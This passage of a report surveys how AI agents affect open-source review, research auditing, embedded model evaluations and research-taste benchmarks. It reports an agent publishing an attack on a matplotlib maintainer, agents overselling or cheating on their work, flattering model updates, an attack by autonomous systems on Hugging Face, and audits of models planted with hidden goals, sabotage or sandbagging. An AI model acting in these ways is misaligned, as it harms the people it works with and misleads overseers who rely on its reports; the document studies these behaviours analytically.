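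In an early study of such problems, published in August 2025, METR gave 18 real tasks from two large open-source projects to Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Each task had taken the projects' own maintainers between 20 minutes and four hours. The agent passed the maintainers' tests, which it could not see, 38% of the time. METR's staff then read 15 of its solutions and found none that a project could merge without changes.

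Four of the 15 had passed every test. All four lacked adequate tests of their own, three had poor documentation, and three had problems such as bad formatting. METR estimated that a person would need an average of 26 minutes to make each one ready to merge, about a third of the time a maintainer had needed for a whole task. This was a small study of one early-2025 model with basic tools.

METR's *Many SWE-bench passing PRs would not be merged into main* (March 2026) reports a blind review by four maintainers from three projects. They reviewed 296 AI-written solutions, most of which had passed automatic tests, and 47 human solutions that the projects had already merged, without knowing whether a person or a model had written each one. They accepted only 68% of the human solutions, so METR adjusted the models' scores to account for this, turning a 34% acceptance rate into 50%. Even after this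 adjustment, the maintainers would have rejected about half of the AI solutions that passed the tests.

Some of the rejected solutions were badly written, and some broke other code or did not fix the problem. But the agents had only one attempt, while a human contributor can usually respond to feedback. The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, which is more than a year old.

FrontierCode, the benchmark with the warnings task, tests slightly newer models. For each task, maintainers listed what they would require before merging a solution, and a solution that misses any essential requirement scores zero. In June, Opus 4.8 did best, averaging 51.8% on all 150 tasks and 13.4% on the hardest 50, though stronger models have come out since. Cognition, which created the benchmark, also makes a coding agent. The maintainers spent more than 40 hours preparing each task, which is reasonable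 for a benchmark but not for an ordinary bug that takes an hour to fix.

### What a merge proves

Reviewers make mistakes too. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) examined 30 merged changes that agents had written to make software faster. Nine brought no significant improvement or made things worse. Most of the tests that came with the fixes also passed on the old, slow code, so they could not show that anything had improved. FrontierCode avoids this by running an agent's tests on the original code, where they should fail. Maintainers could do the same with little effort.

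A rejection is also weak evidence that the agent failed. According to *Who Finishes the Job?* (2026), earlier research found that only 35.7% of rejected pull requests from agents reflected a clear failure by the agent. *Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?* (2026), which inspected 717 agent pull requests by hand, found that some were rejected because of how the project worked and others without explanation. Some merged requests had needed a reviewer to add code. The share of merged requests is therefore a poor estimate of *p*, the pass rate in the earlier cost formula.

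### More submissions for the same reviewers

The cost formula assumed that an organizer chose between volunteers and a model. In open source, strangers can run the model, cover any computing costs themselves, and send the results to the maintainers, who have to check them. GitHub's *Welcome to the Eternal September of open source* says, "The cost to create has dropped but the cost to review has not."

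Suppose a project's reviewers have time for ten pull requests a week and receive ten, half of them good. Then AI users start sending 20 more a week, and the reviewers pick ten of the 30 at random.

| Submissions per week | Good ones submitted | Good ones merged | People's submissions reviewed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 from people | 5 | 5 | 10 |
| The same, plus 20 from AI, 10% good | 7 | 2.3 | 3.3 |
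| The same, plus 20 from AI, 50% good | 15 | 5 | 3.3 |

In the second row, the project receives more good code than before but merges less than half as much. In the third, AI code is as good as people's and the project merges as much as it used to, but two-thirds of the human contributors get no response that week. Better models would therefore help the software without necessarily helping newcomers. These figures exaggerate the problem, because real reviewers don't choose at random and can reject the worst submissions in seconds.

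The *Contribution policy 2026* (2026) of Godot, a free engine for making video games, describes a similar backlog. The project had too few qualified reviewers before AI arrived, but had managed to ignore the shortage. Some projects are under less pressure. In *Limiting PR creation to “verified” contributors/collaborators*, a discussion among developers of the web framework Django, one participant described low-quality submissions as occasional.

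Inspect Evals relies on automatic checks and a review by Claude. Doing the same would be riskier for matplotlib, because a bad change reaches everyone who updates the library.

An outside contributor who only gives an issue to an AI agent and submits the result may add very little, since a maintainer could have done the same with better instructions and without having to deal with a stranger. A contributor who reproduces the bug, tests the fix and can answer questions about it saves the reviewer some work, with or without AI.

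### Why Jazzband is closing

Jazzband was a cooperative for maintaining Python projects. Its founder, Jannis Leidel, wanted to make the work less stressful by sharing it, so every member could change the code and merge pull requests. Over about ten years, it had 3,135 members and maintained 84 projects. On March 14, 2026, it stopped accepting new members and announced that it was closing (Jazzband, 2026).

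Leidel's first reason was the flood of AI-generated pull requests and issues. Jazzband's rules were based on the assumption that the worst likely accident was a member merging the wrong change, and Leidel no longer thought it safe to let every new member merge changes.

The announcement supports this with two rates. The first is that only one in ten AI-generated pull requests meets project standards. The announcement does not say which projects this covers, who judged the requests or over what period. Leidel wrote of "a world where" this was true in an earlier wording, quoted by Willison (2026) on the day of the announcement, so the rate was probably not a count from Jazzband's own projects. METR's maintainers accepted a much larger share of the solutions they reviewed, but those came from capable agents working on clearly described issues. One in ten may be about right for unsolicited submissions,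 but it is better treated as an impression than a measurement.

Fewer than 5% of the security flaws reported to curl's bug bounty turned out to be real. These were reports, not code contributions, and the quality of reports to curl soon improved.

Leidel acknowledged that Jazzband had older problems. Leidel was its only administrator and had to handle every project transfer and permission change. Volunteers offered to help run it but later stepped back, which Leidel attributed to the lack of a structure to support them. People had asked whether Jazzband was sustainable as early as 2017. In 2021 Leidel presented a plan to expand the management team and seek funding, but most of it was never carried out. Some projects had already left.

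AI therefore seems to have ended an organization that was already struggling. Django Commons, a similar group with five administrators and 15 active projects, has taken over several of Jazzband's projects. Leidel knew of no equivalent for Jazzband's projects outside Django. Jazzband plans to finish transferring projects by the end of 2026 and archive any that nobody takes.

### Curl's security reports after the bounty

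Curl began paying for reports of security flaws in 2019. The program led to 87 confirmed vulnerabilities and more than $100,000 in rewards, but Daniel Stenberg, curl's lead developer, ended it on January 31, 2026, after a surge of worthless reports. By April, Stenberg wrote that such reports were no longer a problem. About 15% to 16% of reports identified a real vulnerability, slightly more than in 2024. He said that almost all reporters were using AI and that most of the reports were very good.

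A team reads an average of 20 reports to find one vulnerability if 5% of reports are real, and fewer than seven if 15% are. But reports were also arriving about twice as fast as in 2025, and a team that gets twice as many reports, with three times the share of them real, has six times as many vulnerabilities to fix. Good reports took even more of the team's time than bad ones had. In May, Willison quoted Stenberg as saying that he was working more than ever and that his wife had become concerned about his hours.

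In November, Anthropic's scanning service sent curl 45 supposed vulnerabilities at once. Stenberg reports in *curl on OSS-Scanner* that five were real, 36 were ordinary bugs, three were not bugs, and one recommended a change that would have created the flaw it described. Some of the suggested fixes were almost exactly right, but more often a person had to write the fix. By then, the team had confirmed 81 vulnerabilities in 2026. In April, Stenberg had predicted about 50 for the whole year.

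### The dispute over a beginner's issue at matplotlib

In February 2026, an AI agent calling itself MJ Rathbun submitted a small performance improvement to matplotlib in response to a "good first issue". Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer maintainer, closed the pull request because matplotlib keeps those issues for human newcomers. Willison reports that the agent then accused Shambaugh of prejudice in a blog post and told him to "Judge the code, not the coder." The agent later apologized. Some people doubted that it had acted on its own, and its anonymous operator eventually contacted Shambaugh.

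The closed request matters more here than the attack, which got most of the attention. In *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, Shambaugh explains that he had found the possible improvement himself. He spent longer describing the solution and measuring its effect than he would have spent making the change. He did the extra work so that a beginner could learn on a low-stakes task and be proud of the result.

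This example uses invented numbers to show how guiding newcomers can eventually save maintainers time. Suppose preparing an easy issue and guiding a newcomer through it takes two hours, and a maintainer could fix it alone in 30 minutes. Each newcomer then takes an extra hour and a half. If one in 40 becomes a reviewer, the project spends 60 extra hours per new reviewer, and a reviewer who works two hours a week makes up for that in 30 weeks. If an agent fixes the issue instead, the project saves a maintainer 30 minutes but gains no potential reviewer. If newcomers submit an agent's code without learning from it and only one in 200 becomes a reviewer, making up the time takes almost three years.

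Godot's maintainers add that they review partly to teach. They find the work tedious but rewarding when it helps somebody who may later join them, and "demoralizing" when their feedback goes to a machine. They argue in their policy that language models can't learn from specific feedback. This is only partly true, since a project can put its advice in a file that every agent reads before starting. But an agent that follows the file still can't take responsibility for the code.

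### Objections to reserving issues for people

Rathbun's complaint has some merit, because users benefit equally from a faster chart no matter who wrote the code. But they lose little by waiting, since matplotlib reserves only non-urgent issues. The complaint would be much stronger if the issue were a serious security flaw.

Matplotlib's maintainers later decided that they would not have merged the fix anyway, because the improvement was too fragile and depended too much on the machine. A reader commented on Shambaugh's post that a human newcomer would have been annoyed at the wasted time. Another replied that a person could at least have learned from the feedback. That is fair, but Shambaugh wanted newcomers to have a real effect, which they can't have through a fix that isn't merged.

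Enforcing the rule is harder because a three-line fix looks much the same whoever wrote it. Rathbun was easy to identify because its website said it was not a person. Someone who submits an agent's work under their own name without disclosing it will often go undetected, so the rule mainly restricts honest people.

Banning AI-written code may also target the wrong problem. In *Proposal to strengthen SciPy AI policy by disallowing writing code using AI*, Jake suggested such a ban for first-time contributors to SciPy, a Python library for scientific computing, but worried that it would put off valuable newcomers. Someone replied that the problem was low effort, which experienced contributors can also be guilty of and which doesn't require AI. Matplotlib's policy lets people use AI to understand the code and get ideas, but not to solve problems they couldn't have solved without it. A beginner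 who follows that rule can still learn a lot from a model.

It is less certain that writing small fixes by hand still teaches what future maintainers need. If agents write most of the code, maintainers will mostly read it, and a newcomer might learn more by looking for mistakes in an agent's fix. But a bad solution is hard to recognize for someone who has never tried to solve that kind of problem. Reserving a few issues that maintainers prepared for teaching seems sensible, but reserving a whole backlog would leave users waiting for fixes that agents could make.

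### Becoming a reviewer

Some reviewing is easy enough for beginners. Matplotlib invites volunteers to verify bug reports, and if two people want to work on the same issue, it asks the second to review the first one's code instead of submitting a rival fix. According to Stenberg, curl has required people to report its less serious security vulnerabilities in public since October 26. He has invited anyone to comment on new reports, propose fixes and help review other people's fixes. Volunteers can take on all of these tasks, but most require more knowledge than correcting a typo did.

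Merging also requires the other maintainers' trust, which newcomers used to earn partly through small fixes. Cabunoc Mayes writes on GitHub's blog that clean code once showed that somebody had spent time understanding a project, but AI can now produce it in seconds. Alexander (2026), an open-source maintainer, describes a stranger who had done almost nothing on GitHub since 2018 and then submitted three sets of spelling corrections written by Claude. The corrections may have been fine, but they did not show that the person cared about the project or could judge other people's code.

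Trusting the wrong volunteer can be disastrous. In 2024, someone who had taken over work from an exhausted maintainer hid a backdoor in XZ Utils, a widely used compression tool. An attacker could use an AI agent to build a helpful-looking record in many projects at once, so maintainers will probably want other evidence of trustworthiness, such as conversations in which a contributor explains a decision. Matplotlib already holds monthly meetings for newcomers. But getting to know people this way takes time from maintainers who are already behind on reviews.

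Projects have responded to this problem in different ways. Godot limits anyone with three or fewer merged pull requests to bug fixes and documentation, unless a maintainer permits something bigger. Beginners can still contribute, but Godot bans AI-written code beyond minor assistance so that they have to learn. The web browser Ladybird went much further in June, when Kling (2026) announced in *Changing How We Develop Ladybird* that the project would no longer accept public pull requests, citing security and the need for a smaller group responsible for the code. Kling acknowledged that many of Ladybird's maintainers had started by sending patches to projects they cared about.

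Newcomers were still contributing code to curl in the spring. Of the 28 people who wrote code for its April release, 12 had not done so before. These counts do not show how many of the 12 used agents or came back for the next release.

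## Auditing AI systems and AI-produced work

Auditors look for unreported faults in finished research or a finished model, and no test can show that they have found them all. They have less information than a maintainer reviewing a pull request, who can see the whole change and usually has automatic tests that have already caught some of its faults. Agents have advanced fastest on tasks whose results are easy to check, so auditing seems a natural job for the volunteers they displace. But agents now do a good deal of auditing too, and some of the most important audits require access that AI companies give to very few people.

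### Looking for errors in published studies

An audit of a quantitative study often starts with running the study's code on its data to see whether it reproduces the published numbers. The auditor then reads the code for mistakes. *AI-Assisted Teams Outperform AI-Led Teams but Not Human-Only Teams* (Brodeur, Valenta and colleagues, 2026) tested how well people and ChatGPT did this at the AI Replication Games, seven one-day events in 2024. The participants ranged from master's students to professors. They were unpaid, but the organizers offered them co-authorship regardless of how well they did.

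The organizers randomly assigned 288 researchers to 103 teams of about three. Each team received an article from a leading social science journal, with its data and code. Teams had seven hours to reproduce a few results, find coding errors, and propose and run two new *robustness checks*, extra analyses that test whether a conclusion holds under different analytical choices. Human-only teams could not use AI. AI-assisted teams could use ChatGPT however they liked. AI-led teams had to do everything through ChatGPT, without reading the article, code or data themselves.

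| Average result | Human-only (33 teams) | AI-assisted (35 teams) | AI-led (35 teams) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reproduced the results | 94% | 91% | 37% |
| Time to reproduce them | 82 minutes | 93 minutes | 180 minutes |
| Major errors found | 1.70 | 0.74 | 0.23 |
| Minor errors found | 1.00 | 1.40 | 0.69 |
| Proposed two good robustness checks | 88% | 86% | 63% |

A major error is one that could affect the study's claims, such as a mistake in a key variable. Human-only teams found more than twice as many of these as AI-assisted teams and seven times as many as AI-led teams. The differences in the number of minor errors found could be due to chance.

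Brodeur and colleagues also sorted the errors by where they occurred. After adjusting for differences between teams, they estimated that AI-led teams found 0.89 fewer errors in the main statistical analysis than human-only teams, and 0.65 fewer transcription errors, such as a missing minus sign in the article. AI-led teams also found 0.41 fewer errors in data preparation, but that difference could be due to chance. AI-assisted teams did as well as human-only teams on data preparation and somewhat worse on the main analysis.

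It is not clear why people found fewer major errors with ChatGPT's help. They may have relied on it too much, but the AI-assisted teams that used it most tended to find more errors, although this pattern is weak because there were so few teams. Human-only teams using the statistics package Stata found more major errors than any other group, which raised the human-only average considerably.

Some of the articles contained errors that the organizers already knew about but had not planted, and the average team missed 85% of them. Brodeur and colleagues estimate that AI-led teams missed 15 percentage points more than human-only teams, which implies that human-only teams missed roughly 78%.

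This is an argument for having many auditors. If each team independently finds 22% of the errors, three teams together will find about 53%, and ten will find about 92%. Some errors are harder to find than others, so the real gain would be smaller. The same arithmetic applies to running an agent ten times, which is much easier to arrange than ten teams of researchers.

Volunteers also have to complete the work. In *Replication Games*, a critical account of replication events, a participant blames group dynamics for poor work and suggests a more prestigious event open only to teams that have reliably completed good replications. The participant would enjoy the work but probably won't return.

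### Reproducing a result is easier to check than finding an error

The AI-led teams used GPT-4 and GPT-4o, which are now very old models, and had to pass files and error messages back and forth by hand. Brodeur and colleagues describe the 37% reproduction rate as a lower bound on what a proper autonomous system could do. Reproducing a study for a leading economics journal costs about $365, so even a system that often failed could be useful for papers that nobody would otherwise check.

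Agents have improved a lot since then. *Life After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) considers what to do with CORE-Bench, a benchmark for reproducing papers, now that it has become too easy. *AI Coding Agents Can Reproduce Social Science Findings* (2026) reaches the conclusion in its title. In *LLM-Assisted Replication for Quantitative Social Science* (2026), an AI system and a human team both tried to replicate a 1996 article. The human team spent about 45 hours on it and was slightly more accurate on some demographic variables. The AI system did better on a figure and two other tables, including the one with the main finding. This is only one article, but the cost of the human team would be hard to justify.

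These studies mostly concern reproduction, which can be checked fairly well against the numbers printed in the article. Error-finding has no such check, since an auditor who finds nothing may have read a perfect study or missed a serious mistake. Agents' success at reproduction is therefore weaker evidence of how well they find errors, the task on which the human-only teams had their clearest lead.

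Knowing the answer in advance also tempts replicators to adjust their choices until the numbers match. The human replicators of the 1996 article found its description of some variables ambiguous, including a scale for measuring racism, and worried about doing this. An agent can try far more combinations of choices than a person, so an auditor should ask how many versions it tried before reporting a match.

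### Why an auditor should not rely on an agent's summary

Agents often describe their own work too favorably. Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, makes Docent, a tool for analyzing records of what agents did. The Docent team looked for overselling, such as calling an unfinished task done, overstating certainty or hiding continuing errors, and found it in 34.7% of transcripts from a collection called SWE-chat and in 5.7% of Transluce's own transcripts.

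Because the two rates differ, neither is a general rate for coding agents. Different users give agents different work, and overselling is probably more common when the work is hard to do or to check. The judge was also a model, Claude Opus 5, although people spot-checked its decisions. METR found a related problem when it reviewed its own tests. Agents had cheated in at least 16% of apparently successful runs on tasks that would take a person more than eight hours.

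A summary can also be accurate and still mislead. Suppose an agent compares two training methods, and its scoring code mistakenly counts blank answers as correct. It reports that all tests passed and that the new method scored 12 points higher. Both statements are true, but the tests only check that data moves through the program correctly, so they don't catch the scoring mistake. An auditor has to read the scoring code or some of the answers it marked correct to find it.

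Reading a sample of full transcripts helps, but the sample has to be big enough. If 34.7% of transcripts contain overselling, a random sample of ten will almost certainly include at least one case. If only 5.7% do, the chance is 44%, and an auditor would need to read about 51 transcripts to raise it to 95%. A careless reader could still miss the overselling in a transcript that contains it.

It makes sense to check favorable results first. Researchers tend to investigate a disappointing result, and may find a bug that way, but they have less reason to question a result they hoped for. A volunteer with no stake in the outcome might be better at this than the person who ran the experiment. But the volunteer needs the code and the transcript as well as the summary, and has to know the subject well enough to spot errors.

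### Agents that audit models for planted flaws

Auditing a model is harder to evaluate because nobody has a complete list of a real model's faults. Researchers therefore plant a flaw in a model and see whether an auditor who doesn't know about it can find it. In one of Anthropic's tests, the model had a hidden goal of exploiting errors in the systems that score answers during training. Anthropic first gave this challenge to four human teams, and three found the goal. The team that failed was the only one without access to the model's internals or its training data.

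Human teams are a poor way to compare auditing methods, since a team that has learned the answer can't try again. *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, published by Anthropic in 2025, introduced three agents that can:

- An investigator could chat with the model, examine its internal features and search its training data. It found the hidden goal in 13% of attempts. It tended to fix on its first theory, so Anthropic ran many copies and had another agent combine their findings, which raised the success rate to 42%.
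- An evaluation builder wrote tests for a behavior that researchers had named. In 88% of runs, its test correctly separated models with the behavior from models without it.
- A red-teaming agent held hundreds of conversations to look for anything worrying. It found seven of ten planted behaviors, but a person had to review the transcripts it collected.

Repeated attempts are less useful here than in decompilation because no compiler can check the answers. Ten independent attempts, each with a 13% success rate, would include at least one correct answer 75% of the time, but someone would then have to pick it out from about nine wrong theories. The red-teaming agent leaves people with a similar sorting job.

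Which behaviors the agents missed matters as much as how many. A reader commented that they had failed to find two of the more dangerous ones: deliberately doing poor research and writing code that only appears to pass tests. Deliberately poor research is harder to spot in conversation than flattery because a model doing it can look like one that is merely bad at research.

Anthropic has since introduced newer tools, including the Petri and Bloom systems used for evaluations. *AuditBench* (2026) tests an investigator agent on 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviors, using 13 different sets of tools. The best tools had a second model write many varied prompts for the model under investigation. Tools that examine the model's internals helped mainly with the easier cases. According to Anthropic, some tools produced accurate evidence, but the agent failed to use it, could not separate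 it from the noise, or drew a wrong theory from it.

This is encouraging for people outside the labs, because prompting a model requires much less access than studying its internals. In the earlier hidden-goal test, though, the internal tools and the search of training data were essential, so the best method apparently depends on the flaw. The failure to draw the right conclusion from good evidence also seems to leave a role for human auditors, but better models may well fix it.

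People and agents can also audit models together. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) gave a person and an auditing agent three models that Anthropic had trained to sabotage the company and two harmless ones. The pair identified all three saboteurs and flagged neither harmless model. This is a good result, but the sample was very small and Anthropic had not trained the saboteurs to hide what they were doing. The human auditor was also a specialist with a company's best tools, not a volunteer.

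### Oddities that outsiders noticed

Planted flaws test whether an auditor can find kinds of problems that somebody has already imagined, but outsiders have also found problems that nobody had anticipated. In early 2023, Jessica Rumbelow and Matthew Watkins, participants in a training program for AI safety researchers, were grouping the tokens in a language model's vocabulary by similarity. Strange tokens kept turning up, including " SolidGoldMagikarp". When they asked a version of GPT-3 to repeat that token, it output "distribute". Other *glitch tokens* produced insults or evasions.

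The likely explanation is that the text used to choose the model's vocabulary differed from the text used to train it. Developers build a vocabulary from strings that are common in a large sample of text, and the username SolidGoldMagikarp appeared very often on a Reddit forum where people count upward together. The training text apparently contained few of those posts, so the name had its own token but the model was hardly trained on it.

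Rumbelow and Watkins found this by accident and could follow it up because the models were public. In 2024, *Fishing for Magikarp*, by Sander Land and Max Bartolo, described an automatic way to find poorly trained tokens from a model's weights, the numbers it learns in training. People discovered this kind of token, and software now finds more examples, much as volunteers on Gravity Spy found new kinds of noise for a classifier to learn.

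A more recent example is the seahorse emoji, which doesn't exist. In autumn 2025, users noticed that chatbots asked to produce it often insisted that it existed, printed a fish or a horse, corrected themselves, and tried again several times. Thousands of people could notice this behavior, but explaining it took technical skill. Theia Vogel investigated it in *Why do LLMs freak out over the seahorse emoji?* (2025), using an open model and a method that shows which word each layer of the network would predict. The model seemed to form a representation of a seahorse emoji normally, but it had no matching token to print, so it printed a similar one.

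Users have also found more serious problems. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that flattered people and agreed with them far too readily. Users complained within days, and OpenAI withdrew it. The company later explained in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* that its automatic evaluations and user trials had looked good, and that it had released the update even though some of its expert testers felt something was slightly off. OpenAI had no specific test for flattery at the time, though it could easily build one now.

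Users have an advantage in numbers. Suppose a model does something strange in one conversation out of 100,000. An auditing agent that holds 1,000 conversations has about a 1% chance of seeing it. If a million people have ten conversations each, it will happen about 100 times. Most of the people who see it will ignore it or not realize it matters, but one good report can be enough. This kind of auditing suits beginners because it takes almost no training. It is also largely accidental, and companies can use a model to search the same conversations if their privacy rules allow it.

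### What a finished model cannot show

Until recently, outside evaluators often tested only the final version of a model, shortly before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) gives three reasons why this is not enough. A model can cause harm while the company is still using it internally. Many risks depend on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitoring covers every use of the model. And a model may behave better because it recognizes that it is being tested.

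Apollo's main example is an attack on the AI company Hugging Face by OpenAI's autonomous systems, which became public in the summer of 2026. The problem arose well before the models involved were finished, so Apollo argues that testing a final version could not have caught it. An auditor would have needed to see the training process and the company's internal use of its models.

Anthropic was the first to agree to this kind of access. On October 15, it announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had begun giving a METR team access similar to an employee's. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the six evaluators received company equipment and a workspace. Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) emphasizes that the company cannot veto METR's conclusions.

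Anthropic let METR publish its main conclusions about risk in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping competitors. METR could report that the redactions had happened and describe some of what was missing. Readers still have to trust METR's judgment, and a volunteer cannot check the central part of its argument.

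### OpenAI's narrower arrangements

OpenAI announced its own program a month later, in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. It chose four organizations and gave each a different job, according to Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. METR will look for misbehavior in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far, including anything the company's own tests missed. Goodfire will study models' internal activity during training. Apollo is sending six people for four months to find out whether training encourages models to work against their developers, and whether anyone would notice. *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes the terms of Apollo's work.

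Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* sets out the conditions for the fourth. Transluce staff will spend six weeks examining whether OpenAI's evaluations detect deception, manipulation and attempts to game scores. They can read the models' raw reasoning, many earlier transcripts and some internal documents. OpenAI must approve each staff member, decides on requests for more access, and can ask for redactions. Transluce may not publish results about models that exist only inside the company, but a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will get the full report.

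OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised "employee-like access" in September, but Transluce says its pilot does not provide this. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, objected that only two of the four groups seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal chat. Employees can point an auditor toward problems that documents leave out. OpenAI answered that assessors can ask to speak to more people, that no standards for such work exist yet, and that it expects to deepen the relationships.

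AI companies have good reason to be cautious about outside evaluators. Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* (2026) reports that companies feared evaluators might carry trade secrets to rivals, and discussed having employees watch the evaluators work. But information about a model's risks can also be commercially valuable, so protecting trade secrets can mean hiding risks. The companies also choose their auditors, and an auditor who hopes to be invited back has some reason to be lenient, even with a contractual right to publish.

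### Which audits volunteers can do

Neither program is a realistic option for people who used to label features or port benchmarks. The METR team at Anthropic and the Apollo team at OpenAI have six people each, all from organizations that the companies selected. More evaluators will probably follow, but they will need to have expertise, pass security checks and follow conflict-of-interest rules. These requirements favor paid professionals over volunteers working in their spare time.

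Other audits need no special permission, as the table shows.

| What the auditor wants to know | What the audit requires | Can a volunteer do it? |
|---|---|---|
| Whether a released model flatters people | Conversations with the model | Yes |
| What causes an oddity in an open model | The model's weights and some computing power | Yes, with technical skill |
| Whether an agent's summary is accurate | Its code and full transcript | Yes, if somebody publishes them |
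| Whether a company's safety argument holds up | The full argument and its evidence | Partly, since companies redact some of it |
| Whether training rewarded bad behavior | Training data and unfinished versions of the model | Only for open projects that publish them |
| Whether monitoring catches misbehavior inside a company | Internal records and systems | No |

The fourth row already has a professional example. In May, METR (2026) published a review of the part of Anthropic's February risk report on the danger from models that automate research, along with an updated review that anticipated changes to the report. A careful outsider could look for gaps in the public version's argument. For the last row, a METR staff member spent three weeks attacking some of Anthropic's internal monitoring and security systems and, METR reports, found several new vulnerabilities, which talking to a public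 chatbot would not have uncovered.

Published transcripts are probably the best opportunity for volunteers. Brodeur and colleagues released the ChatGPT conversations from their events, and Anthropic has released sample transcripts from its auditing agents. A project could divide these among volunteers, have two people read each one, and compare their notes with a model's verdict. Beginners could handle the simpler cases, such as an agent that reports a successful test after the test has failed, though models can check these much faster. People would add most where model judges disagree or miss the same problems. To find those shared misses, volunteers would need to read a sample of the transcripts in which the models flagged no problems.

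Volunteers who want harder work can practice on AI models whose flaws are already known. Anthropic released the AuditBench models and its investigator agent, so anyone with enough computing power can look for a hidden behavior and then check their answer. An outsider could use them to build a track record before asking for access to confidential material, though neither company has said it would accept one.

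## Judging which research is worth doing

Besides auditing existing research for faults, somebody has to decide which research to do next, which seems an obvious job for people if agents run the experiments. Researchers call the ability to do this well *research taste*. Two benchmarks from 2026 appear to give conflicting results on how well models can do it. The best model on one scored only slightly better than chance, while the best model on the other beat human experts.

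The two benchmarks test different kinds of judgment. *TastyBench* (Mahajan et al., 2025), an earlier attempt to measure research taste, separated strategic taste (choosing a problem) from tactical taste (choosing how to tackle it). In TASTE, the benchmark that models find hard, they compare whole proposals. In TasteVal, they are given a problem and choose the experiments.

### How researchers labeled the TASTE proposals

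Baig, Joren and Benton (2026), in *TASTE*, published in August, tested whether models can tell which of two AI safety proposals an experienced researcher would prefer. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the 135 proposals, three for each of 45 research questions. Ten researchers with between six months and four years of experience in AI safety judged them:

1. Four researchers separately scored the three proposals for a question from 1 to 5 and stated how confident they were. They had about six minutes per proposal.
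2. The four split into two pairs, and each pair discussed its disagreements for about four minutes per proposal.
3. Each researcher revised their own scores.

Baig and colleagues then looked for pairs of proposals that one researcher had scored at least two points apart, with strong confidence in both scores. They treated that researcher's preference as the correct answer. They limited each proposal to ten appearances, which left 92 pairs.

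Before the discussions, if one researcher preferred proposal A to proposal B, a researcher from the other discussion pair agreed only 53% of the time. After discussion, agreement rose to 68% when the first researcher was strongly confident. Both steps were needed to reach 68%, since agreement was 49% with discussion alone and 59% with the confidence filter alone. Also requiring a two-point gap raised agreement to an estimated 77% on the final benchmark.

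The 77% figure therefore applies to unusually clear cases. It is also a rough estimate, because many of the pairs combine proposals from different questions, and often no other researcher had scored both proposals. On the 50 pairs where another researcher had scored both, agreement was 83%. One researcher supplied 38 of the 92 labels and another supplied 27, so the benchmark mostly measures how well a model predicts two people's preferences.

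### How the models did on TASTE

Claude Fable 5 matched 60% of the labels, the most of any model. The other 18 models scored between 41% and 59%. Each score has a margin of error of about ten percentage points, so Fable 5's true rate could be as high as 70% or no better than guessing. The margin is also too wide to rank the models. Haiku 4.5, a small model from 2025, scored 56%, while the much more capable Opus 5 scored 51%.

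Fable 5 did much better when the two proposals answered different questions. It agreed with 69% of those 74 labels, compared with 76% for researchers, but with only 31% on the 18 pairs that answered the same question. Models tended to favor whichever proposal answered the question more directly, despite instructions not to focus on this. When Baig and colleagues hid the question, Fable 5 rose to 47% on the same-question pairs but fell to 61% on the others. The 69% is therefore the higher of its two results on different-question pairs, and it has a margin of error of about ten points.

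Baig and colleagues also had five models judge which proposal in each pair was more important, more feasible and more novel. The models mostly preferred the proposals they rated more important. The researchers' labels had little connection with those importance ratings but tended to favor the proposals the models rated more novel. The models could apparently recognize novelty to some extent but gave it almost no weight in their preferences. Better instructions or training might fix that fairly easily.

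The comparison somewhat favors the researchers, because their 77% comes from scores they revised after a discussion, whereas each model worked alone.

### How TasteVal measures the choice of experiments

In *TasteVal* (October 2026), Jaffe and Sherburn gave models eight open-ended problems in AI research. They keep these secret but published one they did not use, in which a model must select the best 500 million tokens of training text from a pool of about 5 billion in nine languages. A small model then trains on the selection, and the score is how well that small model predicts new text.

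The model under test describes an experiment, and a separate coding agent writes the code, runs it, and reports the results. The model then chooses the next experiment, and continues until it has used 40 hours of computing on one H100, a powerful AI chip. The coding agent is always the same, so differences in score should mostly reflect the choice of experiments. Human experts worked under the same limits with the same coding agent, but could not use AI to design experiments or interpret results.

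Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 experts, about three per task, and used the best attempt on each task as the baseline. Their main measure is the *compute multiplier*:

**compute multiplier = expert's computing hours to reach a score / model's computing hours to reach the same score**

The multiplier is the time the expert took to reach the lower of the two final scores, divided by the time the model took to reach it. If the expert ends with a score of 1 after 40 hours and the model reached 1 after 20 hours, the multiplier is 2. Jaffe and Sherburn average the results over six attempts at each task and then over the tasks. They compare the newest models with Claude Opus 5 instead of the experts, then convert the result into a multiplier relative to the experts.

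Claude Opus 5.5 did best, with a multiplier of 2.3 and a 95% confidence interval from 1.15 to 4.37. Its advantage in final quality was much smaller, with 1.14 times the best expert's improvement over a deliberately weak starting solution. A run cost $282 on average, compared with $9,123 for an expert, including salary.

An important reason the tasks suit models is that every submission gets a clear score. When Jaffe and Sherburn made versions of four tasks in which the model did not know how they would score it, Opus 5's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54. With only four tasks, the drop could be due to chance, and the experts in the baseline had still seen their scores.

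The best experts were also better at recognizing noise. They began by repeating an experiment to see how much the result varied, and later ignored any improvement smaller than that variation. Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment. Jaffe and Sherburn found no component new to the literature in any of 540 submissions by models, but the experts' submissions contained none either.

### Why the two results do not conflict

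Opus 5 scored at chance on TASTE and about level with the best experts on TasteVal, so the difference in results comes mainly from the tests' questions.

| | TASTE | TasteVal |
|---|---|---|
| What the model chooses | The better of two proposals | The next experiment on a given problem |
| What makes a choice good | One researcher confidently preferred it | It leads to a better measured result |
| Feedback along the way | None | A report after each experiment |
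| Opus 5's result | 51%, against 77% for researchers | 1.29 times the best expert's efficiency (interval 0.69 to 2.33) |

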